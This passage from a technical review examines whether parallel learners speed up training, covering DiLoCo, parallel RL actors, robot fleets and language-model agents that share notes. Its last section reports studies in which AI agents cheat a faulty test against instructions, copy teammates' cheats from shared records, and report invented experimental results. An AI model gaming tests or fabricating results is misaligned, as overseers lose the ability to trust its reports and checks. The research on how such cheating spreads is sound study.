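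Simulations show the same pattern with somewhat lower figures. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Charles, Teston and colleagues report that for a network of this size to spend half its time computing, the link between sites must carry 105 gigabits per second with data-parallel training and 1.4 gigabits per second with DiLoCo at H = 100.

Four bits per number seem to be about the limit of simple compression. In Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), rounding the differences from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss of a 2-billion-parameter model by 0.09%, while rounding them to 2 bits raised it by 32%.

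### What rare exchanges cost in quality

Charles and colleagues trained networks of 35 million to 10 billion parameters, with one to eight copies that exchanged weights every 30 steps. For each network size, all methods used the same number of tokens. The table shows how much higher or lower the final loss was than with data-parallel training.

| Parameters | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
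|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves with scale. It clearly does up to 2.4 billion parameters, but beyond that the differences hardly change. They tuned the settings separately for each of the smaller networks but predicted them for the two largest, which may hide some further improvement. Total communication fell more than a hundredfold. Communicating only every 30 steps accounts for a factor of 30, and much of the rest presumably comes from DiLoCo's larger batches, which require fewer steps.

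A difference of about 1% in loss noticeably reduces the speedup. Schaipp quotes a published law for how loss falls with more tokens, which predicts a loss of 2.34 for the 2.4-billion-parameter network, close to the measured 2.33. By that law, eight copies would need about 32% more tokens to match the loss of data-parallel training, so their speedup would be about 6 instead of 8 even if communication took no time. Four copies would need about 7% more tokens, for a speedup of 3.75.

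The speedup also depends on which lone learner is the baseline. DiLoCo with one copy, which has no other copies to share with, beat data-parallel training at every size, so part of the method's advantage comes from the outer step, not from cooperation. Measured against one-copy DiLoCo, the speedup of eight copies falls to about 5.4.

DiLoCo does seem to allow larger batches. Charles and colleagues found that doubling or quadrupling the batch seriously harmed data-parallel training but did little harm to DiLoCo. By their fitted law, the best total batch size grows with the number of copies to the power 0.34, so eight copies do best with about twice the batch of one copy, and they then finish in about half as many steps rather than an eighth.

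### Why the copies drift apart

Between exchanges, each copy of the network follows the noise in its own data, so its weights drift away from those of the other copies, and each further step starts from these different weights. *DistP* (2026) shows that, for fixed learning rates, theoretical limits on this drift grow in proportion to the number of local steps.

In the Decoupled DiLoCo experiments, for most of the network, the changes that the copies made to their weights between averaging steps were almost at right angles to one another. If eight copies each move a distance of 1 in perpendicular directions, their average moves only 1/√8, or about 0.35, and goes an eighth of the way along each copy's path. Some of the lost movement is noise, which averaging should remove, but some may be progress. One remedy is to average the lengths and directions of the changes separately, which restores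 the length of the step. With 16 copies, this raised the average score on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5 and on image tests from 28.2 to 33.6. It helped less with eight copies.

The evidence on how long copies can train alone is mixed. Charles and colleagues tried intervals of up to 300 steps and found that long intervals hurt larger networks less. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), by contrast, an interval of 1,000 steps made little difference to a model with 160 million parameters but gave noticeably worse results at 600 million and 1.5 billion. The smallest model was trained on a different dataset, so size may not be the reason. In *FoMoE* (2026), which tested two to eight copies on the same token budget, either adding copies or lengthening the interval made predictions worse.

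The interval between synchronizations can change during training. *AutoLoCo* (2026) reports that, with four copies, a varying interval that reached 750 steps reduced communication but gave a final training loss of 2.831, compared with 2.825 for ordinary DiLoCo. Adjusting the momentum and size of the outer step along with the interval removed this increase in loss.

### Copies that never stop to exchange

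In Decoupled DiLoCo, the copies no longer pause, because the system divides the weights into 24 fragments and sends one in the background at each step, cycling through all of them every 24 steps. A central program merges whichever fragments arrive in time, so the copies also do not have to wait for the slowest one.

With eight copies, test scores matched those of data-parallel training for models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. With 16 copies, the 2-billion-parameter model did slightly worse, mainly on images. With more training data, eight copies of that 2-billion-parameter model went from 0.7 points behind data-parallel training on text after 26 billion tokens to 0.4 points ahead after 1.3 trillion.

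In a real test, the Google team put eight copies of a 12-billion-parameter model in different parts of the United States. Training ran at about the same speed as with all the copies in one place, while data-parallel training over the same links was more than ten times slower. The team calls the comparison with data-parallel training somewhat contrived, because anyone planning a large run of that kind would reserve more bandwidth.

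Another of their experiments comes close to measuring speedup directly. A 2-billion-parameter model was trained with four copies, and extra copies joined for half of the total computation. That total was fixed, so the training time under a perfect division of the work can be calculated exactly.

| Copies while the extra ones were present | Time with perfect division | Decoupled DiLoCo | Data-parallel |
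|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

Decoupled DiLoCo's training time fell in inverse proportion to the number of copies, while its test scores stayed about the same. The extra copies therefore worked at an efficiency of about 1, though the baseline was a group of four copies rather than a single learner. Data-parallel training got no faster until the number of copies had quadrupled, because new copies first had to receive the full state of the model and every step then took longer.

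Some groups now train over ordinary internet connections, where exchanging full gradients at every step is impractical. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, was trained at up to 14 sites around the world with a compressed form of DiLoCo. Each round took 38 minutes of computation and 8.3 minutes of communication, according to *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025). The sites therefore spent about 82% of their time computing. The method in that paper compresses the exchanged differences much further. Volunteers who joined and left as they liked used it to train the 72-billion-parameter model described in *Covenant-72B* (2026). The model's test scores are broadly competitive with those of similar models trained in one place.

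## Reported speedups of more than n: parallel actors in deep reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learner has to produce its data by acting, whereas machines that train a language model divide up existing text. The usual way to get more data is to run parallel actors, which are copies of one policy that act in separate copies of the environment and feed their experience into one network. Some reported speedups from parallel actors are well above n, as L2D2-C's were for certain target scores.

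### Sixteen threads playing Atari

Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to play Atari video games on a single computer with 16 processor cores. They ran up to 16 threads, which are programs that work side by side and share memory. Each thread repeated a short cycle:

1. It plays a few moves in its own copy of the game.
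2. It works out from those moves how the weights of the network should change.
3. It applies the change to the shared network at once, without waiting for the other threads.

They tried this with four learning methods. One-step Q-learning and one-step Sarsa work as in the federated methods, except that a network makes the estimates. Both combine one real reward with an estimate of what follows. N-step Q-learning counts several real rewards before it uses an estimate. Advantage actor-critic, which they called A3C in its parallel form, trains a policy directly, along with an estimate of how good each situation is.

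The table shows how many times faster each method reached a fixed score than it did with one thread, averaged over seven games. The last two columns can be calculated from the others.

| Method | 2 threads | 4 threads | 8 threads | 16 threads | Efficiency at 16 | Gain from 2 to 16 threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step Q-learning | 3.0 | 6.3 | 13.3 | 24.1 | 1.51 | 8.0 |
| One-step Sarsa | 2.8 | 5.9 | 13.1 | 22.1 | 1.38 | 7.9 |
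| n-step Q-learning | 2.7 | 5.9 | 10.7 | 17.2 | 1.08 | 6.4 |
| A3C | 2.1 | 3.7 | 6.9 | 12.5 | 0.78 | 6.0 |

Mnih and colleagues expected that, ideally, the total number of training steps would stay the same as they added threads, giving a speedup of n. Instead, the one-step methods often needed less data in total. With sixteen threads, one-step Q-learning used about two thirds of the thread-hours it needed with one thread, while A3C used 28% more than it did with one.

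Speedups of less than n are more common. An older system, Gorila, ran a similar method, DQN, on 130 machines and on many games reached the original DQN's score more than 20 times as fast. That is an efficiency of about 0.15 if the original DQN counts as one machine.

### Why more actors can need less data

Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, so a network that learns from them in order keeps adjusting to whatever is on the screen. DQN avoids this by storing old frames in a replay memory and training on a random mixture of them. Mnih and colleagues relied on parallel actors for the mixture instead of a replay memory, since sixteen actors are usually at different points in the game.

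If any two of 16 consecutive frames have a correlation of 0.9, averaging the corrections from all 16 reduces their variance by only 9%, whereas averaging 16 independent corrections reduces it by 94%. The 16 consecutive frames are therefore equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones.

Varied exploration may also help, since in the methods that learn values, each thread made random moves at its own rate. Mnih and colleagues believe that extra threads also reduce the bias in one-step methods, which depend heavily on the network's own guesses. That would fit the smaller gains of n-step Q-learning and A3C, but they did not test this explanation separately.

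The last column of the table suggests that the excess speedup comes from the comparison with one thread. Going from 2 threads to 16 should make learning eight times faster if the work divides perfectly, and one-step Q-learning became 8.0 times faster. Nearly all of its excess was therefore already present with two threads. The single thread had neither a replay memory nor other actors to vary its data, so it ran without the part of the method meant to keep learning stable.

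### One learner taking turns

There is a general reason to suspect the single learner whenever a speedup exceeds n. One learner can imitate a group by taking the steps of its members in turn. It makes one move for the first actor, one for the second, and so on, then starts again. With 16 games open at once, it sees the same data and applies the same corrections in the same order as 16 threads would. It can even reproduce their delays by keeping old copies of the weights. This takes n times as long as the group needs, so the best single learner satisfies

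T(1) ≤ n · T(n)

and the speedup over it cannot exceed n.

By this argument, a single thread that played 16 games in turn would have needed about 16/24.1, or 66%, of the time that the single thread took in the one-step Q-learning test. The 16 threads would be 16 times as fast as this better learner. The remaining 1.5-fold gain is real, but it comes from a better way of learning that a single processor could also use. Playing 16 games in turn would not help a single A3C thread, because the ordinary single thread would be faster.

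The argument assumes that switching between games takes no time, that all processors are equally fast, and that the environment can pause. The second assumption can fail on real hardware. Each processor core usually has some fast memory of its own, so a group of cores may be able to keep data in fast memory that a single core would have to fetch from slower memory. Pausing is easy in a simulator but not for a robot on a moving production line.

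### Rare rewards and unlucky runs

Rare rewards alone do not produce a speedup above n, though Nath and colleagues expect one when agents search for such rewards in parallel. If every attempt has a 1 in 243 chance of finding the reward, as for a random agent in L2D2-C's two-level mazes, a lone learner needs 243 attempts on average. Twelve independent learners need about 20.7 rounds, for a speedup of 11.7. The speedup falls slightly short of 12 because two learners sometimes succeed in the same round.

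Parallel search can be more than n times as fast when a lone learner can get stuck. Suppose a run solves a task in one hour half of the time, and otherwise settles on a poor policy and takes 100 hours. One learner needs 50.5 hours on average. Among ten learners, at least one almost always finishes in an hour, so the group needs 1.1 hours on average and is 46 times as fast.

A lone learner that alternates between ten fresh attempts needs about 11 hours, so the speedup falls to 10. If it knows that good runs take an hour, it can start again after every failed hour. It then needs two hours on average, and the ten learners are only 1.8 times as fast. The speedup of 46 mostly measures how long the first learner kept going with a bad run.

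### Counting steps instead of scores

Mnih and colleagues measured how long training took to reach a given score. Many later papers report how much experience a system processes per second, which is easier to scale.

*DD-PPO* (Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) trained simulated robots to walk to a given point in buildings they had never seen. DD-PPO forgot old tasks in the comparison with L2D2-C, but it was designed for one task at a time. It uses data-parallel training, but each graphics processor gets its examples by running its own simulations. Compared with one processor, 8 processors handled 7.3 times as many steps per second, 128 handled 107 times as many and 256 handled 196 times as many. Efficiency therefore fell slowly, from 0.91 with 8 processors to 0.77 with 256.

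These figures would equal speedups in learning only if the network learned as much from each step in a large group as in a small one. The limit on useful batch size in data-parallel training makes that doubtful for very large groups. For example, 256 processors collecting up to 512 frames each produce up to about 131,000 frames per round, all from the same version of the policy.

Wijmans and colleagues used 64 processors to train an agent on 2.5 billion steps in under three days. One processor would have taken about 180 days. The agent failed on about one in a thousand test episodes, and its routes were within 3% of the shortest possible. But it had reached 90% of its best performance after 100 million steps, so most of the computation went into gaining the last 10%.

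### Agents that explore alike

Copies of one policy can also repeat one another's work. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018), in *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this duplication can be severe even when agents share every observation immediately.

In one test, each agent had to choose one of ten corridors and walk to its end, where it found a reward of unknown size. Agents set off at different times. A common rule for exploring, called optimism, is to choose whatever might plausibly turn out best. Agents with the same data and the same rule make the same choice, so the early agents all entered the corridor with the most uncertain reward. Later agents tried the next corridor only after enough agents had reached the end of the first. Optimistic agents matched the average loss per agent of 100 agents with varied choices only when there were 100,000 of them.

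Randomness alone is not enough either. In a second test, agents started in the middle of a chain of 100 positions, with a large reward at one end and an equally large penalty at the other, without information about which end was which. Some agents drew a new random guess at every step, so they kept turning round. After 150 steps, such an agent is typically only about 12 positions from its start, while the nearer end is 49 away. Adding more of these agents did not noticeably reduce their losses.

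Dimakopoulou and Van Roy's remedy, seed sampling, gives each agent a fixed random number at the start. The agent combines this number with the group's shared data to form its current guess about the world. Agents with different numbers try different things, but each sticks to its plan until new data give it a reason to change. On the chain, about half would go left and half right, and as soon as one reached an end, the rest could head for the reward.

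In a larger test with 10,000 agents looking for the best route through a network, optimistic agents lost 49.9% more reward than agents with seeds, and agents that kept redrawing their guesses lost 191% more. *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Van Roy, 2018) extended the idea to problems of more practical size. All these results measure lost reward, not time, but they show that a group's efficiency depends on whether its members seek different information.

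### Waiting for slow agents

Agents also waste time if they have to wait for one another. In DD-PPO, some simulated buildings take much longer to run than others, since their files range from 135 megabytes to 8 gigabytes, and one slow building can hold up every processor. Wijmans and colleagues therefore stopped data collection on the remaining processors once 60% or 80% had finished. With this rule, training scaled almost as well on buildings of mixed sizes as on buildings of similar size, and the trained agents were no worse.

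The other solution is to stop waiting altogether. In AFedPG, a method from Lan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous Federated Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Updates*, a server updates the shared policy whenever any agent sends a correction, and returns the new policy to that agent alone. If agent i takes a time tᵢ to play one episode and compute its correction, N agents deliver

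- N/t_max corrections per unit of time if they wait for the slowest, which takes t_max
- 1/t₁ + 1/t₂ + … + 1/t_N if they do not wait

The gain depends on how many agents are slow. The table shows the results of the two formulas for eight agents whose times range from one to four minutes.

| The other six agents | Corrections per minute, waiting | Corrections per minute, not waiting | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
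| All as fast as the fastest | 2.0 | 7.3 | 3.6 |
| Evenly spread between the two | 2.0 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| All as slow as the slowest | 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

The fastest agent alone would deliver one correction per minute. With evenly spread agents, the group is therefore only twice as fast as its best member if it waits, and 3.9 times as fast if it does not.

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (Lan, 2026) reports experiments on four simulated robots in which the slowest agent took about four times as long as the fastest. Groups of four and eight agents that did not wait for one another needed much less time to process the same number of episodes.

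A slow agent's correction, however, is based on a policy that the server has since replaced. AFedPG scales every update to a controlled length, so a late correction cannot move the policy far. It also sends each agent a policy extrapolated along the latest change, by an amount that depends on the delay. Without this extrapolation, results were unsatisfactory.

Lan and colleagues prove that each of N agents needs about 1/N as many episodes as one agent using a comparable method. The comparison again favours the group, because they mention another single-agent method whose requirement grows as 1/ε² rather than 1/ε^2.5, where ε is the allowed error. Ignoring constants, the group's guarantee beats that method's at ε = 0.01 only with more than ten agents, although that method does more computation per step. They also acknowledge that the single agent's settings were poor on Humanoid, the most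 complex of the four robots.

*Towards Understanding Asynchronous Advantage Actor-critic* (2020), a theoretical analysis of A3C, avoids the effects of hardware in another way, by measuring speedup in samples per worker. This is a rough substitute for time because the workers never wait.

### Fleets of real robots

Physical robots cannot run faster than real time, so adding robots is one of the few ways to gather experience sooner. *SOP* (2026) measured the effect of doing so with two-armed robots that restocked grocery shelves. The robots all ran one pretrained policy and sent their experience to a central learner, and a person could take over when a robot was about to fail. The table shows how long the robots took to reach 80% success and how well they did after three hours. The speedups match those in the paper, and the efficiencies and robot-hours are calculated from the times.

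| Robots | Minutes to 80% success | Speedup | Efficiency | Robot-hours used | Success after 180 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173.6 | 1 | 1 | 2.9 | 80.5% |
| 2 | 126.5 | 1.4 | 0.69 | 4.2 | 88.7% |
| 4 | 71.7 | 2.4 | 0.61 | 4.8 | 92.5% |

The paper calls this approximately linear, but four robots used 1.65 times as many robot-hours as one. The single robot ended barely above the 80% target, and it would not have reached a target of 85% within the three hours.

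In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), robots learned to pick up a bowl and put it down elsewhere. Four robots reached 80% success after 147 episodes each, and eight robots after 64 each. A single robot needed about as many episodes as each robot in the group of four, so the speedup over one robot was about 1 with four robots and about 2.3 with eight. Both are well below n, even though doubling the group from four to eight more than doubled the speed.

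The paper attributes this to the background. A lone robot always sees the same scene, which is easier to learn, while a fleet has to cope with different scenes, cameras and hardware. The lone robot therefore learned a narrower skill, and the time-slicing argument applies to this comparison only if the lone robot moves between all the robots' workplaces.

Larger fleets have produced high success rates, though not speedups. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) describes 16 two-armed robots whose shared policy averaged 95% success on eight tasks. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots learned to pack a phone and its accessories into a box. After the same training time per robot, the policy from 16 robots failed in 16 of 120 trials and the policy from 96 robots failed in 2. Both were tested on robots that had not taken part in training. With only eight robots, the policy became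 worse than the one they started with, possibly because they had collected too few successful examples.

The robots did not wait for one another. When the researchers replayed the day's records as if every policy update needed one new episode from each robot, they found that the fleet would have collected only 33% as many episodes. A typical robot took 4.1 minutes per episode, including pauses, but a round, in which every robot had to finish an episode, took 9.3 minutes. Faults accounted for only a small part of the loss. One occurred somewhere in the fleet about every 22 minutes, but faults took up 1.3% of the robots' time because each robot restarted on its own. If every fault had stopped all 96 robots for ten minutes, the fleet would have kept 74% of its episodes.

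The work required of people may limit such fleets before computing power does. Operators had to reset the scene and judge whether each attempt had succeeded. In an earlier stage, when they also corrected the robots' movements, enlarging the fleet eventually stopped improving performance on two of the five tasks and worsened it on a third. One possible reason is that the operators could not keep up with so many robots.

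## Language-model agents that share experience

Language-model agents are programs in which a language model plans, uses tools and acts over many steps. Robot fleets learn by updating the weights of one policy, but language-model agents can also learn while their weights stay fixed. An agent writes down what it discovers, and other agents read those notes before they act. The notes may contain lessons from past attempts, instructions for a procedure (often called skills), working code or a log of experiments. The agents don't exchange gradients or need the same underlying model, because any language model can read text.

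Few studies measure how the time to reach a fixed performance level changes with the number of agents. Most compare scores after a fixed amount of work, and several use only one group size. *Agent Plasticity* (2026), for example, plots agents' results on new tasks against the cumulative cost of learning, not against n.

### How an attempt becomes a shared note

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *XferAgent*, describe a typical design:

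1. Record: after each attempt, the agent condenses what happened into a short note and marks it as a success or a failure. A failure note describes the strategy that did not work, not the wrong answer.
2. Share: the agent removes the task and the final answer and adds the note to a common collection, which merges near-duplicates.
3. Select: for a new task, an agent looks for notes on similar tasks and prefers those that have helped other agents.
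4. Read: the agent puts the best few notes, its own and other agents', into its prompt.

Notes do not always help. Without notes, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly answered 48.2% of 301 questions that require several steps and tools. Five earlier memory systems lowered that to between 41.9% and 47.5%, while XferAgent raised it to 52.2%. An agent scored 46.8% with only its own notes and 50.8% with only shared notes, so most of the gain came from sharing.

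Li and colleagues also tried groups of two, four and eight agents. Each agent practised on 20 questions from a pool of 105, and the groups then answered 60 new ones. They scored 40.4%, 47.2% and 55.0% respectively, averaged over three levels of difficulty. Since each agent practised equally, the larger groups learned more in the same time. But this test did not include a lone agent or measure how soon a group reached a given score. Li and colleagues also point out that they cannot separate the effect of group size from that of the larger groups' greater total practice. If the agents drew their questions independently, the group of eight saw about 86 different questions in its 160 attempts.

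Chance may account for part of the gain. In another test, on 45 questions, Li and colleagues changed two settings that turned out not to affect which notes the agents read. The scores still ranged from 46.7% to 57.8%, a spread of 11.1 points, compared with the 14.6-point difference between two agents and eight.

### Three laboratories and a paper server

Schmidgall and Moor (2025), in *AgentRxiv*, come closer to measuring a speedup. They built a server where automated laboratories, each a team of language-model agents, upload papers and search for each other's. The laboratories looked for better ways of prompting a small model to solve 500 mathematics problems. Three laboratories that shared their papers reached 76.2% accuracy after seven papers, while a single laboratory needed 23 papers.

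Each laboratory wrote 40 papers, so the seven papers are probably a count per laboratory. If so, the speedup with three laboratories is 23/7, or about 3.3, measured in papers per laboratory. Measured in hours it is about 3, because each paper took slightly longer when the laboratories ran side by side. The three laboratories would have needed 21 papers in total, about as many as the lone laboratory's 23.

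The advantage was smaller at the end. After 40 papers each, the three laboratories' best method scored 79.8% and the lone laboratory's best scored 78.2%, a difference of eight problems. By then the group had spent $279.60 and the lone laboratory $92.00. The group also picked its best method from three times as many attempts at the same 500 problems, which made a lucky top score more likely. Three further lone runs averaged 77.4%, compared with 78.7% for the three sharing laboratories.

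A lone laboratory's own earlier papers made a bigger difference. Without access to them, it stalled below 74%. A single learner that keeps good records can therefore get much of the benefit of a shared archive.

### Teams that run machine-learning experiments

In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) varied the number of agents. The agents try to improve a program that trains a small language model for five minutes, judging each change by the model's loss on unseen text. Analyst agents propose changes, and experimenter agents test them. All the agents can read the best program so far, a log of all experiments, lists of dead ends and a forum where agents criticise proposals before using computing time to test them.

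A team of nine agents reached a loss of about 0.978 after 34 experiments in total, while a lone agent needed 65. That comparison rests on one run each. In two repeat runs, the team ended at 0.9780 and 0.9795, and the lone agent reached 0.9773 when it continued to 83 experiments. The team's advantage was clearer from a better starting point. Starting at 0.9777, the team found seven improvements in 93 experiments and the lone agent found none in 100, so the speedup from that point is undefined.

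Gao and colleagues also compared four team sizes, running each once. They could not run all the agents at once, so they projected how many cycles a team would need if its agents worked in parallel, each acting once per cycle. Their projections equal the number of experiments divided by the number of agents, including analysts, who do not run experiments. The last column uses only the number of experimenters as the divisor.

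| Agents | Experimenters among them | Experiments in the run | Final loss | Cycles, projected by Gao and colleagues | Cycles, counting experimenters only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 51 | 0.9777 | 26 | 51 |
| 4 | 2 | 38 | 0.9778 | 10 | 19 |
| 9 | 6 | 71 | 0.9777 | 8 | 12 |
| 14 | 9 | 50 | 0.9821 | 4 | 6 |

By either count, nine agents are three to four times as fast as two, an efficiency of about 0.7 relative to the pair. These figures compare the lengths of whole runs, however, and the team of nine had already reached its final loss by about experiment 45. Fourteen agents finished soonest but never did as well as the others. On a protein-binding task, results got worse with every increase in team size, from a correlation of 0.87 with two agents to 0.51 with fourteen.

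Gao and colleagues measured speedup by the clock only for adding graphics processors to a fixed team of agents. An experiment took 9.7 minutes on average with one processor, 6.4 with two and 4.4 with four, for speedups of 1.5 and 2.2. If Amdahl's law applies, roughly three of the 9.7 minutes go to reasoning and other work that more processors cannot shorten, and the speedup cannot exceed three or four. The team of agents used more tokens than a lone agent, though within the same order of magnitude.

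A single agent can also use parallel hardware. The developers of SkyPilot, a tool for launching jobs on cloud computers, gave one agent 16 processors for the same kind of task. It reached its best loss in about 8 hours, compared with 72 for a simulated agent with one processor, at a total cost of under $300. The 72 hours is about the time 700 experiments would take at ten an hour. A real agent with one processor could use each result to choose the next experiment and might need fewer experiments, so the ninefold speedup may be too high.

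More agents also achieve little if they have to queue for results. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a system with over a thousand agent sessions in which graphics processors were busy only 13% of the time while other jobs waited, because each job reserved its processor during slow preparatory steps. After a restart that removed most of this delay and made other changes, the system tested 3.6 times as many candidates per hour on the same processors. The developers concluded that progress was limited by the rate of reliable measurements, not the number of agents, but they did not test this by varying the number of agents.

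*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) shows why comparing scores can hide a speedup. Across 10,469 experiments run by agents, the gap between the best score and its estimated ceiling shrank in proportion to N^(−0.11), where N is the number of experiments, so ten times as many experiments close only about 22% of the remaining gap. But ten agents that could run those experiments independently would still reach any given score ten times sooner.

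### Sharing or working alone

Agents with the same weights tend to try the same ideas. When Gao and colleagues ran six agents that couldn't see each other's results, five of them made the same first improvement, halving the batch size, within their first two experiments. After the six had run 50 experiments in total, the best had reached 0.9833. A lone agent that ran 50 experiments in a row did better, reaching 0.9790, because it could build each one on the last. The isolated agents also found different later improvements, which none of them could combine.

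Agents that shared a log of results but could not discuss proposals needed about 1.85 times as many experiments as a full team to reach a similar loss, partly because they still repeated each other's tests. In the full system, an analyst's two proposals must explore different directions and avoid ranges that have already failed. These rules vary what the agents explore, roughly as seed sampling does for reinforcement learners.

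*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) tested sharing among coding agents that rewrite their own tools and procedures. In each of 30 rounds, two agents read each other's code changes and records of failed tasks, and each then produced a new version of itself. In the comparison system, one agent at a time evolved over 60 rounds and saw only its own history. Both systems produced 60 agents, at about $13,000 per run. The best agent from the sharing system solved 71.0% of a set of real software problems, and the best from the comparison system solved 56.7%. The first of these had combined eight of the nine most useful tools that Weng and colleagues identified. The second had five, because the other four had appeared in separate branches and never reached it.

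Sharing also helped agents recover from faults. When Weng and colleagues planted bugs in an agent's code, the agent repaired them in an average of 1.4 rounds with a healthy partner and 5 without one. The researchers did not vary the group size, so the results do not show how the benefit grows with n. As with parallel actors, a single program could get the same results in twice the time by evolving the two agents in turn.

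### What fits in a prompt

In SKILL, every agent can store every module, but a language-model agent has to read what it uses, and its context, the text it can take in at once, is limited. In some of the XferAgent tests, an agent could read at most ten notes, with a limit of about 2,400 tokens. An AgentRxiv laboratory read five earlier papers from the server before writing its next one, even when more than a hundred were available. As a group grows, each member can therefore read a smaller share of what the others have found, and choosing what to borrow matters as much as it did in MOSAIC.

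Communicating in messages can also hurt teams of agents that do tasks together without learning anything lasting. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams with single agents on equal computing budgets. On financial analysis, where agents can study different sources separately, the best type of team did 80.8% better than one agent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, every type of team did worse than one agent, by 39% to 70%. In one case, an agent looked up a recipe and another checked the inventory before a third took the only necessary step.

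Teams used 58% to 515% more tokens than a lone agent. Kim and colleagues explain that agents must compress what they know into messages, which loses information and leaves fewer tokens for reasoning. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that tokens per agent were lowest in teams of about eight building web applications and higher in larger teams. A group that learns by discussion would also use extra tokens and lose information, and tasks that depend on one another would limit it as they limited MOSAIC.

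### Copying mistakes

Agents can copy errors as easily as discoveries. In AutoScientists, everyone builds on the current best program, so a change that only seemed better by luck spoils every later comparison. Gao and colleagues therefore make agents repeat any experiment whose gain is less than twice the typical noise of a single run. Even so, a new program that is only as good as the old one will appear to beat it by more than that margin about 8% of the time. Schmidgall and Moor found that some of their laboratories' papers reported invented results, and they had to check the code and output by hand before they accepted a score.

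In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how cheating spreads. The agents wrote code for problems that had one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. They could report the fault or submit honest code that failed, but the instructions forbade code that merely produced the answer the test expected.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could read a record in which a teammate's cheat was labeled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. Cheating spread even when an AI reviewer rejected it. The reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves.

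Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and could see the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

A cheat may spread so well because it is useful. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, so a teammate's cheat was the only working example an agent could find, and the "accepted" label made it look permitted. Agents pick up good methods from a shared log in the same way. Shared cheats can also distort measured speedup. If the target is a score on a flawed test, a group that shares a cheat reaches it sooner, and T(n) falls although the agents have not learned the task. *100 DeepMind agents were told not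 to cheat. 14% did anyway*, from The Next Web, reports such a case, in which a shared library automatically stored every proof the checker accepted, including fraudulent ones that other agents then found.

Cheating sometimes carried over to new work. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a second problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents without that experience. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39% cheated. In the large networks, no agents cheated on the second problem.

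Whether agents cheat also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may depend on the setting. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, especially when they came early. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning in the team's chat reduced that number to 12, and two reduced it to 2. But once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.
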